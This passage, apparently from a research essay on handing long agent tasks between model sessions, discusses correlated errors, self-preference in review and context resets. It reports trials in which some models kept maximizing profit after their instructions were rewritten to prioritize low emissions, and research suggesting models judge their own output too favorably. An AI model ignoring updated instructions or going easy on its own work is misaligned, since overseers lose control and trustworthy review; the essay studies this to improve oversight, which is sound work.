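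A successor that is the same model can also keep pursuing an outdated goal. In another trial, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed GPT-4o-mini's drift but not its own earlier course, although the researchers had suspected that a model would be especially prone to follow its own log. The two trials differ too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to expect that using the same model keeps a chain on its current goal.

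### A second look with the same eyes

The benefit of a second look (*C* in the equation for a handoff's net effect) could be much smaller when the predecessor and successor are the same model, because their errors may be correlated. If they are, the successor is more likely to miss a fault that the predecessor missed.

Suppose that the predecessor and the successor each overlook 20 percent of faults. If *m* is that share and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of faults that both overlook is

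*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two sessions each overlook 20 percent of errors and their misses are uncorrelated, both overlook the same 4 percent, so the successor catches four fifths of what its predecessor missed. With a correlation of 0.5, both overlook the same 12 percent, and the successor catches two fifths. With a correlation of 1, the successor catches none of what its predecessor missed.

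The strength of the correlation should depend on where an error comes from. If a model has learned a wrong convention in cosmology, every session starts with the same error. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, no matter how often the harness sampled them. Other errors come from the context window. An agent may misread a test result early in a session and then interpret everything that follows in that light. A new session that doesn't inherit this interpretation has a good chance of noticing the mistake, even though the model is the same. In the port of Bun, for example, Sumner's reviewers saw the code but not the author's reasoning, and they caught the memory error.

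This conflicts with the advice to give the successor the full log, which helps it continue the work but also passes on its predecessor's interpretation. A harness could have the successor inspect the files and write down any problems before it reads the log, then check the log to see which of them its predecessor had already considered. This would use extra tokens and could cause false alarms.

A model may also judge its own work too favorably. Menon and colleagues cite research by Panickssery and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues suggesting that more advanced models can recognize their own output and prefer it to other models' output. A successor that is the same model might therefore criticize its predecessor's work less than a different model would.

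A handoff may weaken this bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a blind spot in which models fail to correct errors in their own output, although they can correct the same errors when they come from someone else. A model receives a conversation as a series of messages labeled by author, so what counts as its own output depends on how the harness presents it. In a continuing session, the model's earlier work is labeled as its own, but after a context reset the same work arrives as files and a note from a previous agent. If the blind spot depends on this label, a reset could restore some of the benefit of a second look without a change of model.

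The evidence from long tasks is only mildly encouraging. In the full-log trials by Ganz and colleagues, Haiku's messages appeared to Opus as its own, with no notice that the model had changed. In another test, the researchers inserted a message saying that a different model had done the earlier work. Opus then solved 70.5 percent of tasks instead of 69.3 percent, at slightly higher cost, but the gain is small enough to be chance. Dropping the log helped more, raising the figure to 72.1 percent. However, these trials counted solved tasks rather than corrected errors, and the earlier work really had come from another model.

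Another model's history sometimes helps a model avoid repeating its own failure. In the physics tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 44.9 percent with its own history and 52.7 percent with that of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B. DeepSeek's answers hit the length limit and broke off in 15.2 percent of later sessions with its own history, but in only 6.3 percent with Qwen's. Nearly all of the improvement came from cases where DeepSeek's own history already contained a cut-off answer. This result comes from only 20 series of problems and may not hold elsewhere, but this sort of failure could keep carrying over from session to session in a chain that uses one model.

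A developer worried about such failures could let the same model continue the work and have a different, equally able model check it occasionally. To test whether the second model is worth its cost, the developer could plant known errors in the files before a handoff and count how many each model finds.
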